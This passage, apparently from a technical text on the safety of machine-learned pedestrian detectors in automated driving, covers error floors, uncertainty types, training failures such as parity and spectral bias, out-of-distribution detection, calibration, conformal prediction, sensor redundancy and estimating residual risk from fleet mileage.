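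An extra input never raises the lowest achievable error, because a function can ignore the input, but it may not reduce that error either. If the thermal camera registered warmth in 60% of patches with a pedestrian and 40% of patches without one, "no pedestrian" would still be the better answer for warm and cold patches, and the error would stay at 30%. Sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention lens flare, which distorts a video image, and manhole covers, which cause false radar reflections.

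A longer history can add information, as another sensor would. Earlier frames may show a man walking behind the van, or the woman approaching the kerb without slowing down. Abrecht and colleagues exclude new kinds of sensor from their analysis because these would change the tasks of the system's components. For a team working under that assumption, the floor depends partly on a design decision that somebody else has already made.

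### Estimating the floor

Developers can estimate the minimum error by asking many people to label each image. If 15 of 50 people see a pedestrian, the estimated minimum error for that image is 30%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this method in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. With too few labels per image, the estimate is too low on average, and with only one it is always zero. They prove that the estimate is on average at most 0.28 percentage points too low for a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with about 50 labels per image.

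On the same dataset, the estimated floor was higher than one network's test error of 0.05%, which would be impossible if both referred to the same task. Ushio and colleagues explain that the 50 people saw shrunken images, whereas the original labels came from the full-size pictures. Disagreement among people therefore measures what they can see under particular conditions, and a network may extract more information from the same pixels.

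### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric if it would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities p(y|x), as with the 30% patches. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and is usually also defined as removable with more data. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too, so it is irreducible only for a given input.

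*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data can reduce, contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. In a traffic version of the proof, a foreign road sign means either "stop" or "give way", and the developers consider both equally likely. All their training images come from their home country, where the sign does not exist. Mutual information counts the uncertainty about the sign as entirely epistemic, because knowing the sign's meaning would remove it. No number of extra images from home would reduce this uncertainty, but one labelled image of the sign from abroad would eliminate it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

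Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also difficult to measure. Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks trained from different random starting values. Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same, and that under other training conditions the disagreement depends on the scale of the starting values. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a related problem in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as networks grow. *Position* (2026), a paper on representing uncertainty, cites several experiments in which aleatoric measures were better than epistemic ones at recognising out-of-distribution inputs, the opposite of what most researchers expect.

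Better-designed models may separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty more cleanly. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes training separate parameters for each, one set on prediction errors and the other on ambiguous labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, and the aleatoric estimates followed the disagreement among annotators. These results are evidence that the distinction is useful, but low correlation alone does not make either estimate correct. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, write that no definition is universally accepted, and they have released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true uncertainty. For now, a high epistemic score is weak grounds for collecting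 more images of the same streets.

### Parity and vanishing gradients

Training can fail even if the input determines the answer and the network is large enough to compute it. The standard example is parity, where the answer is whether an unknown subset of the d input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with 10d hidden units, more than enough to represent any such function. Training became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

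Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. At any given setting of the parameters, the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with functions fixed by the network. No fixed function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets. Averaged over all 2ᵈ parities, the squared size of the part of the gradient that identifies the target is therefore at most

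G² / 2ᵈ

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For 30 bits this is about a billionth of G². A gradient computed from n examples also contains noise with a squared size of roughly G²/n, so it would take around a billion examples to make the signal visible in a single step. The bound holds for every architecture, which is why a deeper or wider network does not remove the problem.

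Another algorithm solves it easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which of the 30 bits belong to the subset, and 40 random examples identify the subset with probability above 99.9%. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out that the usual impossibility proofs assume worse noise than real training has, and that gradient training can learn parities with one highly artificial network. But they also prove, without assuming such noise, that standard training of two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions, a continuous relative of parity, from any practical number of examples.

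Training can stall without being trapped in a local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a simplified class of models that can represent parity. From every imperfect setting of their parameters, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. But some regions are so flat that gradient descent may take extremely long to leave them.

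Ordinary networks do learn parities when only a few bits matter. Barak (2022) reports in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that they learn them abruptly, after a long period in which the loss shows no progress. According to a bound cited in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), learning a parity of k out of d bits takes on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples. With 100 bits, that is 10,000 examples for k = 3 and 10 billion for k = 6.

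Recognising pedestrians is much easier than computing parity for gradient training to learn, because partial knowledge helps. Seeing a leg makes a person more likely, whereas knowing 29 of the 30 relevant bits doesn't help predict their parity. Extra labels can supply this partial knowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to judge whether an odd or even number of images in a group showed a downward-sloping line. With only the final answer as a label, training stopped making progress as the groups got larger, even over 20,000 steps. Networks that also received a label for each image learned much faster, in runs of 2,500 steps.

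### Spectral bias

Gradient training also learns some functions much sooner than others. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the waves' amplitudes rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1.

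Frequency here means how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes, not the amount of fine detail in a single image. In networks whose behaviour during training is close to linear, the error splits into patterns that each shrink as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ depends on the pattern. When a pattern with λ = 1 has shrunk to 1% of its original size, one with λ = 0.1 is still at 63%. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) shows that the patterns that shrink quickly are those that dominate the dataset, and that low frequencies are a common special case.

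This bias is often useful. When Rahaman and colleagues added rapidly varying noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network learned the true labels first and the noise later, so stopping early gave better results. The same bias delays learning when a small change in the image should change the answer. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency errors can remain after the loss has levelled off. A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that the network has reached its limit.

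### Accuracy against robustness

Developers may also ask for two properties that conflict. Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on the most harmful small change to each image. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such networks with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. On ordinary images, the robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

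Some of this conflict is inherent. Where the correct output jumps, as it does at KITTI's minimum box height, no detector can be right on both sides of the jump and also ignore tiny changes. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four standard image datasets, apart from a handful of noisy examples, images from different classes differ by more than twice the size of the usual attacks. A function that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists.

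Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a more general result for two classes. If the classifier can take any form, training against input changes of size ε moves its decision boundary by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. Earlier proofs of a severe conflict between robustness and accuracy applied to linear classifiers. With finite data, however, the new theorem requires about ε^(−Cd) examples for inputs of dimension d, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1, d = 10 and C = 2, that is about 10²⁰ examples.

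*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the trade-off persists in its setting even with unlimited data. The classes are overlapping bell-shaped clusters, so some inputs inevitably lie close to inputs of the other class.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predict that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate about the same limit for people, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Most of the present shortfall in accuracy on such images thus seems to come from limited data and inefficient training, but reaching the limit with the methods of 2024 would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

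### Choosing a remedy

Bartoldson and colleagues made their prediction by training networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitting the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. Developers of a pedestrian detector can fit the same kind of curve to its miss rate. In the invented breakdown of the 1.7% miss rate, the network's size accounted for 0.3 percentage points and the finite sample for 0.6. If α and β were both 0.5, four times as many images would lower the rate to 1.4%, and four times as many parameters to 1.55%.

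The constant E would include the other 0.8 points, of which 0.5 were irreducible and 0.3 came from imperfect training, but the curve cannot separate the two. In the fits by Bartoldson and colleagues, E also depended on the quality of the training images, so it does not measure missing information alone. Developers need further experiments, all using correctly labelled test images from the conditions of use.

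| Change | Result | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Add more images from the same source | Error on new images falls | More data |
| Add a few images from other places or conditions | Error there falls, although more of the same had not helped | Different data |
| Train a larger network on the same images | Errors fall on both training and new images | A larger model, or better training of the small one |
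| Train the small network to copy the large one | The small network now does as well | Different training, since its size was sufficient |
| Train longer, from other starting values or with intermediate labels | Errors fall on both training and new images | Different training |
| Add lidar, thermal images or earlier frames | Error falls where the other changes had failed | A new sensor or a longer history |

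The fourth test matters because a larger network can also be easier to train. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that, for some functions, a network needs far more width to learn them from noisy gradients than to represent them. However, if the small network fails to copy the large one, the cause could still be either its size or its training.

A low training error does not rule out missing information. Real patches are almost never identical, so a large network can memorise which ambiguous training patches contained a person and still be wrong about at least 30% of new ambiguous patches. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. Distinguishing a miss rate of 1.55% from one of 1.7% by two standard errors would require about 57,000 pedestrians in each of two independent tests, or fewer if both networks are tested on the same pedestrians.

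## Detecting and containing errors during operation

The released detector will still make errors, whatever remedies the developers choose. Burton lists three common methods for catching them in post-processing: suppressing outputs for out-of-distribution inputs, redundant calculations and plausibility checks.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Most reuse a network that is already trained.

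The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier's last layer gives each class k a number z(k), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(C))]

The score is the largest softmax probability. It is 94% for the logits 4, 1 and 0, but only 40% for 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so an input with the second set of logits is more likely to set off the alarm.

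Distance scores use the features, the numbers in the layer before the logits. Developers compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector v from a class is

(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. A deviation of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 1, but as only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 4.

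A third score, which researchers also use to estimate epistemic uncertainty, is the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks. Suppose one network assigns a crop a 90% probability of showing a person and another assigns it 10%. Their average is 50%, the same as if both had assigned 50%. Developers distinguish these cases using entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. They take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is 0.53 bits for the networks that disagree and zero for those that agree.

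Developers usually set the threshold by running new images of familiar kinds through the detector and choosing the value that accepts 95% of them. This requires no unfamiliar images and fixes the false alarm rate at 5% as long as conditions stay the same, but it doesn't determine how many unfamiliar images the detector will accept.

### Benchmark results

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, an accurate ImageNet classifier. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the best score for each test set wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold.

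| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as one showing a Denison barb (a type of fish) that is labelled as an electric ray. The set is unusually hard because people had already mistaken these images for familiar classes. However, choosing the best score separately for each set overstates performance, because developers do not know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input will appear.

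Larger models have not closed the gap between easy and hard cases. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.994 on a standard set of dataset pairs for a distance score on features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. But when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the largest DINOv3 model, the best score still accepted 64.4% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. A score that works well on one network can also fail on another. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that on images very different from ConvNeXt-B's training data, the energy score, which combines all the logits, had an AUC of only 0.53 for that network, while GEN, another score based on the logits, reached 0.90.

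Models that process both text and images can compare an image with the names of things outside the familiar classes. The best such model accepted about 51% of Fi-ImageNet-1k as familiar when a language model generated these names, but only 6% when it was given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. It can therefore recognise most of these objects as unfamiliar, provided someone has anticipated them and supplied their names.

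Fitting a detector on examples of unfamiliar images can make test results misleading. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear function of the features to separate CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from other datasets. Its AUC was 0.945 when the unfamiliar test images came from the same dataset as those used for fitting, but 0.747 when they came from a new one. A score that used no unfamiliar images reached 0.808. The linear function had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. On ImageNet, it still did slightly better than the score on new datasets, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.891.

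A safeguard that scores an object detector's boxes cannot flag an object the detector missed, because there is no box to score. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on objects absent from their training classes. On average, the systems correctly flagged about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled training classes, and only 3% to 9% of those least like them. They drew no box around most of the rest. Lowering the confidence needed for a box would give the safeguard more candidates to check, but also more false ones.

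### When detection is possible

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing. Confidence scores measure uncertainty between known classes, so confidence can be low for a familiar photograph that shows several objects and high for an unfamiliar object that resembles one class. Distance scores depend on features that the network learned in order to tell the known classes apart. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks need not learn what separates cats from dogs, and a distance score on such a network detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUC of only 0.537. In another experiment, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

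In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a learner trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. They prove that no algorithm can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, if the detector is a fully connected network and the distributions are otherwise unrestricted, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

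An image missing from the sample may be unfamiliar, or familiar but rare, and the learner has the same data in both cases. The number of possible digital images is finite, so the theorem permits learning in principle, but in the worst case the sample would have to contain nearly every familiar image.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a more hopeful result for the case where every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept an input if it is within τ of a training example and raise an alarm otherwise. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training sample fills the region of familiar inputs. For high-dimensional images, filling that region may take an impractical number of examples.

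The theory is consistent with the benchmarks, where plants are easy to detect but look-alikes are hard. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work in every case.

A good safeguard should detect unfamiliar objects but still accept familiar ones that look different. If it raises an alarm for every pedestrian in light snow, the car will stop in conditions it might have handled. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports that all the methods of the time had considerable difficulty doing both. Training a network to do the first can make it worse at the second. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by over 10%.

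### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a safeguard catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, gives false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 950 |
| Familiar | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of 50,900 alarms are correct, or about 2%. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A stricter alarm threshold can achieve this, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

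At 30 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate means 90 false alarms a minute. Acting only after three alarms in a row would cut the rate to about 0.01% if frames were independent. Consecutive frames are not independent, so a familiar scene that causes one false alarm will probably cause several.

### Calibration

A planner can also use the detector's confidence to decide how cautiously to drive. The confidence must then be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often detections are correct. In Burton's example, about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Miscalibrated confidence is commonly corrected by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen using labelled data. Dividing the logits 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the top probability from 94% to 74% without changing the order of the classes.

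A detector's calibration depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 84.4% of the time by day and 40% of the time at night. If 90% of these boxes are from daytime, 80% are correct overall and the detector is calibrated at this score. If half are from night, only 62% are correct.

A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless. If 1 in 100 image crops shows a person, a model that always outputs a 1% probability is calibrated but cannot distinguish crops that show a person from those that don't.

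### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The version that Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Take n labelled examples that were not used in training. For each, compute a score that is high if the correct label looks unlikely to the model, such as 1 minus its predicted probability.
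2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 examples, this is the 900th smallest.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A crop with probabilities of 60% for "pedestrian", 30% for "cyclist" and 10% for "background" gets the set "pedestrian or cyclist", and the planner can allow for both.

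The guarantee needs no assumption about the quality of the model. It needs exchangeability, which means that changing the order of the examples, including the new one, would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among all the scores, so it is among the lowest 900 with a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise this probability.)

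The 90% is an average over all inputs. If 90% of crops were taken in daytime, the set could contain the correct label for 95% of daytime crops and only 45% of night crops and still meet the target. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups and have enough examples. Zhou and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

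Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, but the resulting loss of coverage varies and is sometimes very small. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that coverage fell by roughly 10% on photographs from wildlife cameras. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) found that coverage on microscope images of cells missed its 90% target by an average of 5.4 percentage points, sometimes above it and sometimes below. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that coverage changed by less than one percentage point on two text datasets.

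Several extensions address shift, each at a price:

- Under covariate shift, developers can apply importance weights to the calibration scores. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the guarantee is exact only if they know the weights and the calibration data cover the inputs met in operation.
- *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights so that a few examples cannot determine the threshold. On wildlife cameras at new sites, this kept coverage close to the 80% target, with less variation than competing methods.
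- For gradual change, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives recent examples more weight. If each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99, an example from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a current one. The loss of coverage is small if the heavily weighted examples resemble the new input's distribution.
- Zhou and colleagues train a second model on a small labelled sample from the new conditions to predict where the old model fails. They calibrate on further labelled examples from those conditions, which restores the average guarantee.
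- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own labels when no new ones are available. Their method reduces the loss of coverage but produces larger sets.

A 90% guarantee is far too weak for a pedestrian detector, but a much higher target can produce prediction sets that contain almost every label. The guarantee also covers only the image crops that the system classifies, so it excludes people for whom the system never proposed a box.

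### Limits on where and when to drive

Some checks do not use the learned model, so its errors do not affect them. A car can check that it is still within its ODD by comparing its position with a map of approved roads, measuring rain with a separate sensor and calculating the height of the sun from the time and place.

Checks on operating limits detect only conditions that engineers have specified. For example, they would not flag a man carrying a mattress across an approved street in dry daylight, because the scene violates none of the limits.

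### Plausibility over time

Pedestrians do not vanish, so a detector that sees a person in one frame and loses them in the next may have made an error. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) turned this idea into a formal rule for a simulated car. The detector had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, and a monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one failure, low sun made the detector miss a nearby person for 12 consecutive frames.

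In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The result of 29 out of 31 also favours the monitor, because the failures were defined using the same rule that it checks. If the detector never detects a person, the monitor has no earlier detection to compare with. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%.

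### A second sensor and common failures

Suppose a camera misses 1.7% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%. In this invented example, both sensors do worse when a person is mostly hidden, so their misses are independent within each row of the table but not overall. If they were independent overall, both sensors would miss the same person in only 1.7% × 5% = 0.085% of cases, or fewer than 9 in 10,000.

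| Pedestrians | Share | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In clear view | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Mostly hidden | 10% | 8% | 32% | 2.56% |
| All | 100% | 1.7% | 5% | 0.27% |

The two sensors together miss about 27 people in 10,000, more than three times as many as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. Engineers therefore need to measure joint failures directly or show that they have found the common causes. A parked van can block both sensors, and a power failure can disable both. Two networks with different designs may still miss the same objects if both were trained on labels that omit them.

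The benefit also depends on how the car combines the two sensors' reports. If it brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses 0.27% of pedestrians but responds to false alarms from both. If it brakes only when both sensors report a person, it responds to fewer false alarms but misses 6.4% of pedestrians.

### Matching safeguards to causes

Out-of-distribution detection targets unfamiliar inputs. Label errors and shortcuts are harder to catch because they produce confident errors on images that look familiar. For example, if annotators skipped half-hidden people, calibration on the same labels confirms the detector's confidence that these people are background, and conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the wrong label, "background".

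| Cause of the error | Safeguard that may help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of object or weather | Out-of-distribution detection, limits on the ODD | The features resemble a known class, or the ODD does not mention the condition |
| More night driving than in the test | Tracking how often each condition occurs | No single image looks unfamiliar |
| People missing from the labels | A second sensor with independently made labels | Both sets of labels omit the same people |
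| Reliance on a shortcut, such as zebra crossings | A sensor that does not register the shortcut, plausibility over time | The detector never sees the person |
| Too little information in the image | Calibrated confidence, a second sensor | The same obstacle blocks both sensors |
| A network too small for rare cases | A second sensor or a larger network | Both fail on the same cases |

### What the car does after an alarm

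An alarm prevents harm only if the car can respond safely. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, for example by making a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, which may be a second model or a simpler controller. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example by driving more slowly and leaving more distance to the car in front.

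Stopping can itself cause an accident. Sudden braking on a clear motorway may lead to a rear-end collision, and a car that halts in a tunnel or on a level crossing endangers its passengers. Pulling over may require the same cameras that triggered the alarm. A backup network trained on the same data has a similar weakness.

In the base-rate example, there are about 53 false alarms for every correct one. Stopping at each alarm therefore reduces harm only if a correct stop prevents, on average, more than about 53 times the harm that a needless stop causes. Slowing down causes less harm when the alarm is false, so it can be justified at a much lower share of correct alarms. But it may not be enough to save a person directly ahead.

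Waiting for more evidence reduces a monitor's false alarms but lets the car travel further before braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres during a half-second wait, then needs another 12 to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, the alarm comes too late for the car to stop before reaching them.

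## Estimating the residual risk

Some errors will get past every safeguard. Before release, developers have to estimate how much harm these errors will cause and compare the estimate with an acceptance criterion, the limit below which residual risk counts as tolerable.

### Choosing the limit

Countries and industries set this limit differently. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) lists four principles that regulators already use. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a new medical device in the United States must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The fourth principle, minimum endogenous mortality, uses the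 natural death rate of the people least likely to die as a reference for how much risk a new system may add.

For automated cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework requires a positive risk balance, meaning that at each level of injury, the system's injury rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1 must be below the rate for human drivers. A reduction in slight injuries therefore cannot make up for additional deaths.

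The limit also depends on where the car drives. Werling and colleagues note that a narrower ODD can make the criterion stricter, because people may have fewer accidents within it. Other fields may have no human record for comparison. Dong and colleagues suggest judging an underwater inspection robot against human divers, but warn that data on the divers' performance may be lacking.

### Burton's condition

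Burton turns the criterion into a condition on the learned function. Let A be the assumptions about an input, for example that a pedestrian is within the critical range. Let G be the guarantee, for example that the system detects this pedestrian accurately enough to avoid a collision. If P(i) is the probability of input i in the ODD, the system is acceptably safe when

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

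AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds. An AC of 99.99999% tolerates one failure in 10 million.

The condition weights each input by its probability, so a detector that meets it when most driving is by day can fail it when more driving is at night.

Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise P(i) for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Any sample omits some rare scenes, and the mix of scenes changes with the season, the place and the car's own behaviour. In practice, developers use the measured failure rate, which is the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests that satisfy A. Every test counts equally, so the test set has to contain each kind of scene about as often as it occurs on the road.

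Burton also wants tests to include edge cases, because these are more likely to expose failures. The more edge cases a test set contains, the more its results must be reweighted to estimate the failure rate on the road.

### The chain from trigger to harm

Even a correct failure rate must still be converted into a rate of harm. Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate by multiplying the rate of a scenario by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, a collision and an injury, each given the steps before it. The table applies the same idea to a pedestrian detector, with invented numbers. The trigger is low sun behind a pedestrian, and an encounter is any approach to a person on or near the car's path.

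| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Probability per encounter up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger occurs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The detector misses the person | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| No safeguard catches the miss | 0.05 | 1 in 1 million |
| The person is hurt | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |

A fleet with 100 million encounters a year would hurt about 10 people a year in this way.

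The figure of 0.05 has to be measured on misses in low sun. A safeguard that uses the same camera as the detector may fail in half of those cases, even if engineers measured a failure rate of 0.05 across misses of all kinds. With 0.5 in place of 0.05, the risk is 1 in 1 million per encounter and the fleet hurts about 100 people a year, although the detector and the safeguard each perform as they did in their separate tests.

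Measuring the share of low-sun misses that get past the safeguard takes many such misses. If 10 of 200 get past, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9%. Collecting 200 low-sun misses in ordinary driving would take about 10 million encounters. Engineers can get as many by staging low sun about 1,000 times, but then they have to show that staged low sun affects the sensors the same way as real low sun.

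The estimated total risk is the sum of the risks from all known triggers. It leaves out unknown triggers, so developers need a separate allowance for types of scene missing from their data.

### The rule of three

Developers can also skip the chain, drive the car and count the harm. Suppose that n independent trials produce no failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

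(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show directly that the risk per encounter is below 1 in 10 million, the fleet would need 30 million independent encounters without an injury. If one person is hurt in n encounters, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016), for the RAND Corporation. The death rate for American driving was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

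A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. It would average three deaths over that distance, with only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, developers need to observe roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

If a robotaxi fleet drove 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound would be 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The record would be compatible with cars being much safer than human drivers or more than twice as dangerous. The national average is also a poor standard for robotaxis that drive mainly in cities, since it includes motorways and country roads.

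Less severe harm is more frequent, so it provides evidence sooner. The table applies the rule of three to accident figures that Werling and colleagues made up for an example about driving in traffic jams.

| Injury | Human drivers, per billion hours | Hours without such an injury needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 900 | 3.3 million |
| Severe or fatal | 150 | 20 million |
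| Fatal | 10 | 300 million |

A low injury rate supports a claim about deaths only if injuries and deaths occur in about the same proportion as with human drivers. This may not be true of an automated car. It might avoid most rear-end collisions, which usually cause slight injuries, and still fail to recognise a person lying on the road.

### Software updates and new cities

Strictly, the miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them, on the mix of roads it drove. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so that each version covers 12 million miles. If no deaths occur in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 25 per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate.

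Developers can reuse some of the evidence from an earlier version by running the new version on recorded scenes and examining every difference in output. If only the route planner has changed, the old detector tests still apply unless the new planner leads the car into different scenes. A retrained detector is harder to justify, because it can match the old one's test score but miss different people. Recordings also cannot show how other road users would have responded if the car had acted differently.

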